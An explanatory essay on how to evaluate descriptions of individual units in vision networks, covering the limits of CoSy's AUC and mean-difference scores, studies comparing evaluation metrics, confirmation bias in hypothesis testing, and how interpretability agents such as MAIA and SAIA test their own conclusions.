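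The rest of the image needs checking too. Elfatairy and colleagues require every named object to be present, so that a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. A control for a dog on a lawn should likewise still have the lawn. If the generator tends to remove the grass along with the dog, discarding only the images that still contain a dog could leave a set of controls with hardly any grass.

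## What AUC and mean difference measure, and what they miss

CoSy uses two scores, the AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD), to compare activations on concept images and controls. Better controls make both scores more informative, but the scores have weaknesses of their own.

### The two formulas

Suppose there are m concept images and n controls. Kopf and colleagues compare every concept image with every control and define

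AUC = (number of pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation) / (m × n).

A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every concept image activates the unit more than every control does. The second score is

MAD = (mean activation on concept images − mean activation on controls) / (standard deviation of the controls' activations).

The mean difference is the distance between the two means in units of the controls' spread. It is 0 if the means are equal and has no upper limit.

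The AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If every control has an activation between 0 and 0.10, the AUC is 1 whether the concept images all have an activation of 0.11 or 11. With a control mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.03, the MAD is 2 in the first case and 365 in the second.

A few extreme images can produce a high MAD. In an invented example, the control images activate a unit with a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.1. Of 50 concept images, 45 activate it no more than the controls do, also with a mean of 0.05, and the other five activate it at 5. The MAD is then 4.95, although nine tenths of the concept images have no effect, while the AUC is only 0.55. Kopf and colleagues present the two scores as complementary for roughly this reason. The AUC is robust to outliers, and the MAD measures how far the concept images raise the activation.

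### A ceiling on one score and none on the other

Because the AUC can't exceed 1, it has little room to separate good descriptions from excellent ones. In the 2024 check on output units with their true class names, all four classifiers had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while the average MAD ranged from 6.46 for ResNet-18 to 13.12 for ViT-B/16. The descriptions were correct in every network, so ViT-B/16's higher MAD reflects how its activations are distributed rather than better descriptions.

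A perfect detector shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on images with the concept and 0 on all others, and a share q of the controls contain the concept. The controls then have a mean of q and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so

MAD = (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q).

This gives a MAD of 4.4 if 5% of the controls contain the concept, 9.9 if 1% do, and 31.6 if 0.1% do. All three units fit their descriptions perfectly, so a MAD of 10 can't serve as a common pass mark.

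Changing the controls affects both the difference between the means and the spread it is divided by. In an invented example, the dog pictures activate the fur unit at 0.5 on average, and random photographs have a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.1, so the MAD is (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 4.5. With cats, foxes and wolves as controls, the mean might be 0.45 and the spread 0.15, which lowers the MAD to (0.5 − 0.45) / 0.15 = 0.33. The difference between the means shrinks by a factor of 9, and the larger spread reduces the score by a further factor of 1.5.

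The two scores can also rank description methods differently. Kopf and colleagues compared INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on hidden units in six networks. INVERT had the higher average AUC in four networks, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in three of those four. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising an AUC, which may favour it on that score. The disagreement may also be partly noise. With 50 units per network, none of the gaps in those three networks is much larger than its standard error, if we treat the two methods' scores as independent. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, INVERT had an AUC of 0.96 and a MAD of 4.62, while CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.95 and a MAD of 4.98.

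### A high AUC with a low correlation

Like the AUC, the MAD doesn't depend on how common the concept is, provided that the controls lack it. Take the earlier unit with a response rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and let its activation be 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. If a tester draws one concept image and one control without the concept, there are three possible outcomes:

- Only the concept image activates the unit, with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.
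- The two images tie, with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059.
- Only the control activates the unit, with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.9405 + 0.0295 = 0.97. For a unit that is either on or off, the AUC always equals the average of the response rate and the specificity. The MAD is 0.94 / √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.4.

Yet this unit's coverage was only 8.7% when 0.1% of the images contained the concept. The correlation between activity and concept also depends on p, the share of images that contain the concept. The covariance of two yes/no quantities is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rates, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives

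correlation = (response rate − false-alarm rate) × √( p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) ),

where a is the share of all images that activate the unit. If p is 0.1%, a is 1.094%, and the result is 0.94 × √(0.000999 / 0.01082), or about 0.29. The table repeats the calculation for more common concepts and adds F1, which combines coverage and the response rate.

| Images with the concept | AUC | MAD | Correlation | F1 |
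|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 9.4 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 9.4 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 9.4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In the first row, someone who used the description to guess which images activate the unit would miss over 90% of the images that do. Neither the AUC nor the MAD reflects these misses.

### Removing labels and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores to see which can detect a description that is too narrow or too broad. They begin with the made-up "pets" unit, which is active on three of the six animal images. Here, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

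| Description | Response rate | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The response rate is the same for "pet" and the two narrower descriptions, and coverage is the same for "pet" and the broader one. IoU is 1 only for "pet".

On these six images, the AUC is also higher for "pet" (1) than for "dog" (0.875, with ties counted as half). But half of the images show pets, which is unusual for a real collection. If we add 1,000 landscapes that leave the unit inactive, the AUC for "dog" rises to 0.9995, while its IoU stays at 0.67.

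The two tests apply the same idea to real units. Both start with the correct concept labels for a unit:

- The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the fur unit.
- The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal".

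Either change makes the labels a worse match for the unit, so a good score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and recorded how often it fell by more than 0.001. They used real units in eight settings across vision and language models, and simulated units whose activity matched a concept exactly. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for both real and simulated units.

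The table shows selected results for real units.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | pass |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | pass |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | pass |
| MAD | 59.81% | 99.34% | fail |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.81% | 99.99% | fail |
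| Response rate | 45.73% | 99.81% | fail |
| Coverage | 98.66% | 0.00% | fail |

Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's version "inverse AUC". They use "AUC" only for the version in which the concept predicts whether the unit is active, and that version fails the extra-labels test instead.

Their MAD also omits CoSy's division by the controls' spread. Concept images hidden among the controls increase that spread, so CoSy's MAD would probably fall more often in the missing-labels test than the table suggests.

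### Why rarity causes the failures

The effect of missing labels on the AUC is easy to work out for a perfect detector. Removing half of the labels moves concept images into the controls, where they make up a share (p/2) / (1 − p/2). Each of them ties with the remaining concept images and so costs half a point, which gives

fall in AUC = p / (2(2 − p)).

The fall is 0.026 if 10% of images contain the concept, 0.0025 if 1% do, and 0.00025 if 0.1% do. Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues match these figures. F1 falls by a third no matter how rare the concept is.

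The results for real units fit this explanation. Two of the eight settings used bird attributes that appear in at least 5% of the photographs. In those two, the AUC fell in 100% of cases and the MAD in 95–96%. In the other six, the AUC fell in 21–50% of cases and the MAD in 45–50%. The published averages, 52.81% for the AUC and 59.81% for the MAD, therefore combine near-perfect results for common concepts with much worse results for rare ones. For the MAD, a figure near 50% is about what one would expect, because removing labels at random is as likely to raise the mean of the remaining concept images as to lower it.

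The 0.001 cutoff is arguably arbitrary. For the output units of ViT-B/16, lowering it to 0.0001 raises the AUC's result from 21% to 78%, so the AUC usually does fall, but only slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the AUC would fail at any cutoff if concepts were rarer still. Such small falls are also of little practical use, because random variation between sets of 50 generated images would easily hide them.

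Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the missing-labels test with a more realistic error, replacing a broad category with its largest subclass instead of removing labels at random. The AUC fell in 54% of cases, compared with 52% under random removal for the same units. The MAD fell in 52%, compared with 58%. The weakness therefore also appears when a description is too narrow, as when the fur unit is described as "dog".

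### The scores that pass

All five passing scores depend on both coverage and the response rate, or on something close to them.

*Correlation* here means Pearson's correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole collection. It uses the full range of activations, so it needs no threshold.

*Cosine similarity* is the same calculation as correlation but without first subtracting each quantity's mean, so it is sensitive to a constant shift. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of some units that detect bird attributes, cosine similarity became much worse at identifying the correct descriptions (its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, but from 99% to 1% according to their text). The shift is harmless to the network because the next layer can cancel it, so they recommend correlation instead.

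*AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarises coverage and the response rate as the tester varies how confident a label must be to count. If the labels are simply yes or no, it equals

coverage × response rate + (1 − coverage) × share of images that activate the unit.

For the unit in the first row of the earlier table, this is about 0.09, against an AUC of 0.97.

*F1* and *IoU* require a threshold for activity. They always rank descriptions in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

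Passing only shows that a score avoids two particular mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation on units whose correct descriptions they knew, mostly output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0. These are the averages across ten settings (the table's caption gives eight, but the appendix lists ten):

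| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 |
| Response rate | 0.8039 |
| AUC as in CoSy | 0.7569 |
| MAD | 0.6952 |

For the 1,000 class units of ViT-B/16, the MAD had a nearly perfect score of 0.9994, about the same as correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 units for broader categories and included the names of those categories among the candidates. The MAD's score fell to 0.19 and the AUC's fell from 0.94 to 0.81, while correlation still scored 0.94. One likely reason for the MAD's drop is that a unit for all dogs responds to Labradors as strongly as to other dogs, so a near miss like "Labrador" can score as high as "dog".

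These units still have a known, fairly clean concept. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden units may differ systematically, so the exact ranking of the scores could change.

### Concept images hidden among the controls

Missing labels are inherent to tests with generated images, because only the images generated from the description are labeled as containing the concept. If the concept is "dog", any control photograph that shows a dog is mislabeled.

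Defenders of the AUC can reasonably reply that barely responding to missing labels is an advantage when the labels are bound to be incomplete, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept this. The perfect dog detector tested against ImageNet photographs still had an AUC of about 0.94. But with 50 generated dogs as positives and 6,000 unlabelled dogs among the controls, F1 would count all 6,000 as false alarms and give a correct description an absurdly low score of 0.02.

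Oikarinen and colleagues answer that such a score shouldn't be used alone. The calculation treats an unlabelled dog that activates a dog detector the same as a cat that activates the fur unit, because both are controls with high activations. A score that is little affected by the unlabelled dog will also be little affected by the cat, which is the evidence that "dog" is too narrow a label for the fur unit.

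CoSy makes the problem worse by using the same photographs as controls for every description. Two descriptions of one unit can get different scores only if their generated images activate it differently. If pictures of dogs and pictures of assorted furry animals activate the fur unit equally, "dog" and "furry animal" get the same AUC and the same MAD. Dividing by the controls' spread doesn't separate them, since the spread is the same for both. If long-haired dogs activate the unit most, "long-haired dog" gets the highest MAD.

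Reporting the AUC and the MAD together doesn't solve this either, because both fail the missing-labels test. As a remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a separate model judge whether each image, including the photographs, contains the concept, so that the labels no longer depend on the prompt. Another remedy is to combine the generated-image test with an estimate of coverage from photographs.

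### What it takes to measure correlation

Even if correlation is the better score, few testers use it, mainly because it needs a concept label for every image in the collection. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this labeling would cost about $600 for one description of one unit, with three people rating each image. A small random sample isn't enough, because if the concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, a sample of 300 will usually contain no examples of it.

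Choosing images more selectively reduced the number of labels needed. SigLIP, the model similar to CLIP, first estimates which photographs show the concept. The method then favours photographs whose estimate and activation are both far from average, since these contribute most to the correlation. To correct for over-representing these photographs, it gives each sampled photograph a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. The top-and-random sampling that failed the earlier checks lacks this correction. The method reached about the same accuracy as random sampling with one thirtieth of the labels.

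The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. If 100 of 100,000 photographs show the concept, and one person rates each photograph with that error rate, the labels will include 87 correct positives and nearly 13,000 false ones. Even a perfect detector would have a correlation of only about 0.07 with those labels.

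A majority vote of three raters helps, but Oikarinen and colleagues got better results from Bayes' rule, which also accounts for how rare the concept is. If the concept has a 1% prior probability and raters are wrong 13% of the time, two positive ratings out of three give only a 6% chance that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three positive ratings give 75%. Using Bayes' rule required about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together, the two improvements cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720, so cost is now a weaker reason to rely on the AUC alone.

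### How uncertain a score is

Any score from a limited number of images could have come out differently with another set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error for several scores. For the AUC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) ),

where N is the total number of images and ρ is the share that count as concept images. With 50 concept images, 50,000 controls and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.19. More controls would hardly change it, because the concept images are what is scarce. Using 200 of them would roughly halve the limit. The formula covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller when the AUC is close to 1.

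Yan and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from the population of interest. Fifty images from one prompt don't meet that assumption if the claim is about dogs in general, because they share the prompt's framing, style and typical breeds.

A standard formula shows how much the dependence can matter. Let r be the share of the variation in activation that comes from differences between prompts. If each prompt produces k images, then m images carry about as much information as

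m / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With an invented r of 0.2, 50 images from a single prompt are worth about 5 independent images. Ten images from each of five prompts are worth about 18. A tester who uses only one prompt can't even estimate r.

In 2024, Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy's stability by regenerating the images for six classes with ten random seeds, which set the generator's starting noise. The average AUC was 0.998, with a standard deviation below 0.001. This suggests that the seed has little effect, but every run used the same generator and prompt wording. The units were also output units scored with their true class names, so the AUC was close to its maximum of 1 and had little room to vary.

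To include the prompts in the uncertainty, the tester can write several differently worded prompts for the same description and resample at two levels:

1. Draw as many prompts as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, draw from its images in the same way. Do the same with the controls.
3. Calculate the score, then repeat the whole procedure about 1,000 times.

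The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. With only three or four prompts the interval will be rough, but it will still reflect the uncertainty better than one that treats all the images as independent. If the controls also come from prompts, the tester should resample those prompts too.

Yan and colleagues use a similar procedure for the descriptions themselves. They resample the photographs, repeat the search for the best description each time, and use the results to build a set of candidates that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the best description for the fur unit kept switching between "dog" and "furry animal", it would be better to report both than only the one that scored highest on the original photographs.

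Testing many units or descriptions also increases the number that pass by luck. If a tester checks 2,000 units whose descriptions are all wrong, and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five candidate descriptions per unit, there are 10,000 tests, and each would need a p-value below 0.000005. A less strict correction controls the expected share of false passes among all passes. Yan and colleagues build the simplest correction into their limits by dividing δ by the number of candidate descriptions. For a search over 20,000 words, the limit in the earlier example rises from 0.19 to 0.37.

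Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates the winning score. In Kopf and colleagues' check, randomly chosen class names had an average AUC near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 random names would have an AUC of about 0.9. An AUC of 0.9 is much weaker evidence after a search than for a single description fixed in advance. Scoring the winner on new images removes only the part of its advantage that came from chance variation in the images. A wrong description whose images really do activate the unit will still score well.

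## Confirmation bias when the description writes its own test

If a unit responds to fur but is described as "dog", a tester who generates images from that description will get no cats, so the test can't reveal that the unit responds to them too. People often test their own guesses in the same way, using only cases that fit, and psychologists have studied the resulting mistakes since 1960.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

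In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and they wrote down their reason for choosing each set. Wason told them whether each set followed the rule and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

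The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only 6 of the 29 students found it without first announcing a wrong rule. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, 9 announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

The task is hard because the example suggests a narrower rule than the real one. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets follow the real rule, so the answer is yes each time and the guess seems more certain. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set follows the real rule without going up by two.

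### When a positive test can fail

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) argued that people mostly use positive tests, which examine cases that the hypothesis says should succeed. Such tests can be a good way to find mistakes, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Their analysis differed from the common interpretation of Wason's result as evidence that people try to confirm what they already believe.

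A positive test of a unit description is an image that fits it, and a negative test is an image that doesn't. The table assumes that every dog in the test images has fur.

| How the description relates to the unit | Example | Can a positive test expose the mistake? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies wholly inside what activates the unit | "Dog" for a fur unit | No | Yes, with a cat |
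| Includes everything that activates the unit, and more | "Animal" for a dog unit | Yes, with a horse | No |
| Partly overlaps with what activates the unit | "Pet" for a fur unit | Yes, with a goldfish | Yes, with a bear |
| Doesn't overlap at all | "Wheel" for a fur unit | Yes, with any wheel | Yes, with any furry animal |

"Numbers that go up by two" belongs in the first row, because every such set is also in increasing order. "Dog" belongs there too as a description of the fur unit, because every dog the generator draws will activate the unit, no matter how many it draws.

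Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often the better choice when the property is rare. Suppose a share p of all images fits the description, the same share activates the unit, and the two groups partly overlap. The number of images that fit the description without activating the unit then equals the number that activate it without fitting. But the images that fit are a much smaller group to search, so

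P(inactive | concept) / P(active | no concept) = (1 − p) / p.

If p is 2%, a random image that fits the description is 49 times as likely to expose the mistake as one that doesn't.

In the earlier table for the fur unit, a random dog photograph had a 10% chance of leaving the unit inactive, and a random photograph without a dog had a 3.3% chance of activating it. But the tester can choose which negative tests to run. Of the 300 photographs of other furry animals, 270 activated the unit, so a random one of these had a 90% chance of exposing the mistake.

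### When the generator draws only typical examples

A description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that detects dogs, can fail a positive test only if the generator draws other animals. If, hypothetically, 95% of the pictures it generated for "animal" showed dogs, the unit would be active on about 95% of them and the description would pass.

There is some evidence that generating test images from a description can bias the test toward confirming it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If a unit responded only to men in ties, the description "person wearing a tie" would therefore look correct.

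Li and colleagues also tested how much this affects SAIA, their automated agent, which looks for features that affect a vision model's output. They built a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by men, then changed "a person" in the agent's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the detector's bias every time, but it needed more rounds of experiments when the generator was skewed towards men.

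This is only one detector, but a test with 50 images from one prompt would probably be more vulnerable, because it has no later rounds that could reveal the problem. Kopf and colleagues also found that broader terms don't reliably produce more varied images, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to ties. A tester can reduce the problem by prompting separately for several kinds of animal, such as horses, snakes and parrots.

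### Reading ambiguous results favourably

Even with well-chosen images, testers can interpret the results in a biased way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that looking at visualisations can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already expect. Looking at visualisations also makes it easy to pick out the examples that fit, intentionally or not.

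Bad results from generated images are easy to explain away. If pictures of a concept don't activate the unit, the generator may have drawn them badly, and if removing the concept doesn't lower the activation, the editing model may have failed. These explanations are sometimes true, but a tester who looks for them only when the description does badly will judge it too favourably.

Numerical results can also be ambiguous. SAIA identified features that seemed to affect two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and Li and colleagues then checked these findings on real photographs. The table shows how much higher the average score was for images with the feature than without it.

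| Concept | Model | Difference on generated images | Difference on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues call this strong support for their findings. All five differences go in the expected direction, and both YOLOv8 effects are larger on photographs. But the effect for wine glasses almost disappears, and a sceptic could reasonably count it as a failure. CLIP's scores cover a narrow range, so a difference of 0.01 isn't necessarily negligible. Choosing a minimum difference in advance would have settled whether this result counts as a failure, which the averages alone can't do.

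### LINE and the score it searches for

A third kind of bias enters when researchers score a description by the same quantity they used to select it. LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, is a clear example. It searches for a description as follows:

1. It measures the unit's activation on photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, then starts a list with the names of the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones.
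2. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept.
3. Stable Diffusion XL draws five images of the concept. The unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score, which LINE adds to the list.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the language model proposes a broader concept to summarise the top three. LINE scores this too and returns the concept with the highest score.

Every generated image in this search is a positive test. Scoring by mean activation also favours narrow descriptions, because a broader one may cover things that activate the unit less strongly. For one ResNet-50 unit, the starting list included "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66, so LINE returned "weightlifting".

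That description leaves out the pool tables, which had activated the unit more than the dumbbells did, so LINE found one trigger but missed another.

Zaigrajew and colleagues then evaluated LINE with CoSy's AUC and MAD. Because CoSy's controls don't change with the description, a unit's MAD depends only on its mean activation on the generated images. LINE therefore searches directly for a high MAD, apart from differences in the prompts and the specific images. They say they designed LINE's score to align with CoSy.

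On this benchmark, LINE has an average AUC of 0.97 for ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, while the next best method, CLIP-Dissect, has 0.90. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise that LINE might benefit from being so similar to the test, so they also measured the correlation with SigLIP's predictions, which uses photographs instead of generated images.

LINE's main competitor on correlation was Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), a method by Bai and colleagues that generates images to choose among five candidates. DnD had higher correlations than LINE on both networks trained on the scene dataset Places365 (0.064 against 0.051 for ResNet-18, and 0.057 against 0.036 for ResNet-50). LINE did better on the other four networks and had the highest average, at 0.047 against DnD's 0.041.

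But two of those four networks are vision transformers, and a bug in DnD's code affected its results on them. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the remaining four networks.

| Method | How it chooses a description | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | mean activation on generated images | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | match between activations and CLIP's scores | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
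| INVERT | AUC on labelled photographs | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| DnD | activation rank of generated images | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.058 |

LINE scores 0.12 higher than DnD on AUC but slightly lower on correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that fixing the bug would close the gap between the methods. Their doubt seems justified for AUC, but these correlations give little reason to expect LINE to lead on correlation after the fix.

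A comparison within LINE supports the same interpretation. Choosing the best concept from the starting list, without any search, gives an average AUC of 0.90 over all six networks. The search optimises AUC and raises it to 0.95. However, the average correlation between the description's predictions and the unit's activations on photographs rises only from 0.045 to 0.047, and it falls in three of the six networks.

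Zaigrajew and colleagues also replaced LINE's image generator with FLUX, so that the search and the benchmark no longer used the same one. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods, and the correlation barely changed. Sharing a generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead. But the main overlap remains, because LINE still selects descriptions for high activation on generated images and CoSy still gives higher scores for it.

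The correlation is a weak proxy for the quality of a description. SigLIP makes mistakes, and its score for "weightlifting" measures how well the word fits an image, which isn't quite the same as whether the image shows weightlifting. The highest average correlation for any method and network was only 0.081. With 100 units per network, only one of the four gaps between LINE and DnD is clearly larger than two standard errors, if we treat their scores as independent. So the results don't show that DnD is better, but they suggest LINE's large lead on AUC comes partly from what it optimises.

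### CoSy's ranking of methods

Kopf and colleagues' 2024 ranking of methods had a milder version of the same problem. Across six networks, the average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT and from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, while MILAN scored much lower. INVERT usually came first, perhaps partly because it also uses an AUC to choose descriptions.

That advantage has limits, because INVERT calculates its AUC on labelled photographs, while CoSy uses generated images. On DINO ViT-S/8, INVERT scored only 0.73, compared with 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. MILAN's last place is better supported, since it had the lowest AUC and MAD in all six networks.

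The ranking also depends on which words the methods can choose from. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that CoSy had added the datasets' class names to the usual vocabularies of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, so they removed these for their own comparison. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.96 in the earlier study, and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.87 instead of 0.95. (Some of the difference may come from testing different units.)

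### Agents that design their own experiments

An agent can avoid some of these problems by choosing a new kind of test after seeing the results of the last one. Rott Shaham and co-workers introduced an early example, MAIA, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA is a language model with tools for generating images, editing them and measuring a unit's activation. It proposes, tests and revises hypotheses about the unit.

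To evaluate the resulting descriptions, Rott Shaham and co-workers had a separate language model write prompts for positive images, which should activate the unit strongly if the description is right, and neutral images, which should not. Like the teapot controls for "dog", neutral images don't help rule out a broader description. Rott Shaham and co-workers list confirmation bias among the pitfalls that make human supervision necessary.

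SAIA builds on MAIA by testing its own conclusions. It studies a model that detects some object, such as a vase, and looks for other features that raise the model's score, such as flowers in the vase. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. The low-scoring images still show the object but lack the feature, so they are much better controls than images of unrelated objects such as teapots. If the two average scores are too close, SAIA revises its hypothesis and tries again, for up to ten rounds, though most runs finish after two to four.

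In one case, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector responded more strongly to educational settings. But some images in educational settings scored low, and the high scores seemed to go with a child interacting directly with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis. Positive tests can expose hypotheses that are too broad in this way.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial detectors with known preferences. Their main measure was the share of 20 generated images for which the description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA's results generally improved from round to round. It did better than a MAIA-style agent, and better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so the improvement didn't come just from having several attempts to choose from.

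However, this measure closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer to the known answer. For detectors with strong preferences, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the alternatives in 59–62% of cases, where 50% would mean no advantage. This advantage is much smaller, but it is better evidence because SAIA didn't optimise for this comparison.

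Li and colleagues also built ten detectors with two preferred features each. Five required both features, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five required only one, so a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach would score high. SAIA identified both features in four of the first five detectors, but in only one of the other five. The MAIA-style agent never identified both.

Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts this difference. If the detector requires both features, "wooden bench" is too broad, and a picture of a wooden bench in an office exposes the mistake. If either feature is enough, "wooden bench" is correct but incomplete. Every picture of a wooden bench then scores high, and only a non-wooden bench on a beach would reveal the second feature. Ten detectors are too few to be sure, but Li and colleagues similarly suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one feature.

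SAIA was also less successful with preferences that go against common associations, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates and may lead to confirmation bias.

### When the evaluator already knows the answer

Researchers sometimes check an agent by comparing its descriptions with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show why this can mislead. They studied language model circuits, groups of components that together perform a task, such as working out who receives a gift in a sentence.

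An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 proposed and tested hypotheses about each component, using its tools 14.2 times on average. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those that human experts had published for six tasks. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results to read.

Claude had also learned some of the answers beforehand, since it could list the components of one well-known circuit and explain what they did without running any experiments. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of the experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially when the proportion exceeded 70%, so it must have used the experiments to some extent. Smaller amounts of scrambling had little effect, which could mean either that the model relied on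 memory or that it could still detect the original pattern.

The published descriptions weren't always reliable either. Other researchers had described one component as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 examples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Scoring the agent against the published description would have penalised the agent for questioning it.

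Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't depend on descriptions. If two components have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together. On all five tasks they tested, the experts' groups scored better than random groups, and the agent's average score was between the two. The test doesn't measure whether a group's description is correct. A vision researcher could similarly check whether units with the same description respond to the same photographs.

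### Tests that a wrong description can fail

The most direct way to avoid confirmation bias is to use images on which two rival descriptions disagree. For "dog" and "furry animal", the tester can use furry cats and hairless dogs. A furry cat is a negative test of "dog" but a positive test of "furry animal", so the result will count against one of the two descriptions whether or not the unit activates.

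Each such picture, like the hairless dog in the earlier example, can shift the odds sharply, while ordinary pictures of furry dogs hardly change them.

The tester first has to think of rival descriptions. Someone testing "dog" is unlikely to propose "dog or car" without looking at photographs that activate the unit.

The person or model that writes the test should not be told which description the tester favours. SAIA uses a separate language model to write its test prompts, but that model is given SAIA's conclusion and instructed to validate it. It would be better to give the model several rival descriptions in random order and ask for images that distinguish them. SAIA already withholds the hypothesis from another tool, which describes images for the agent, so those descriptions can't be biased towards what the agent expects.

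Whoever removes faulty images shouldn't see the activations. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty ones, and in 80% of these trials SAIA detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored the wrong images. This is useful, but an agent that can see the activations might also ignore images because they contradict its hypothesis.

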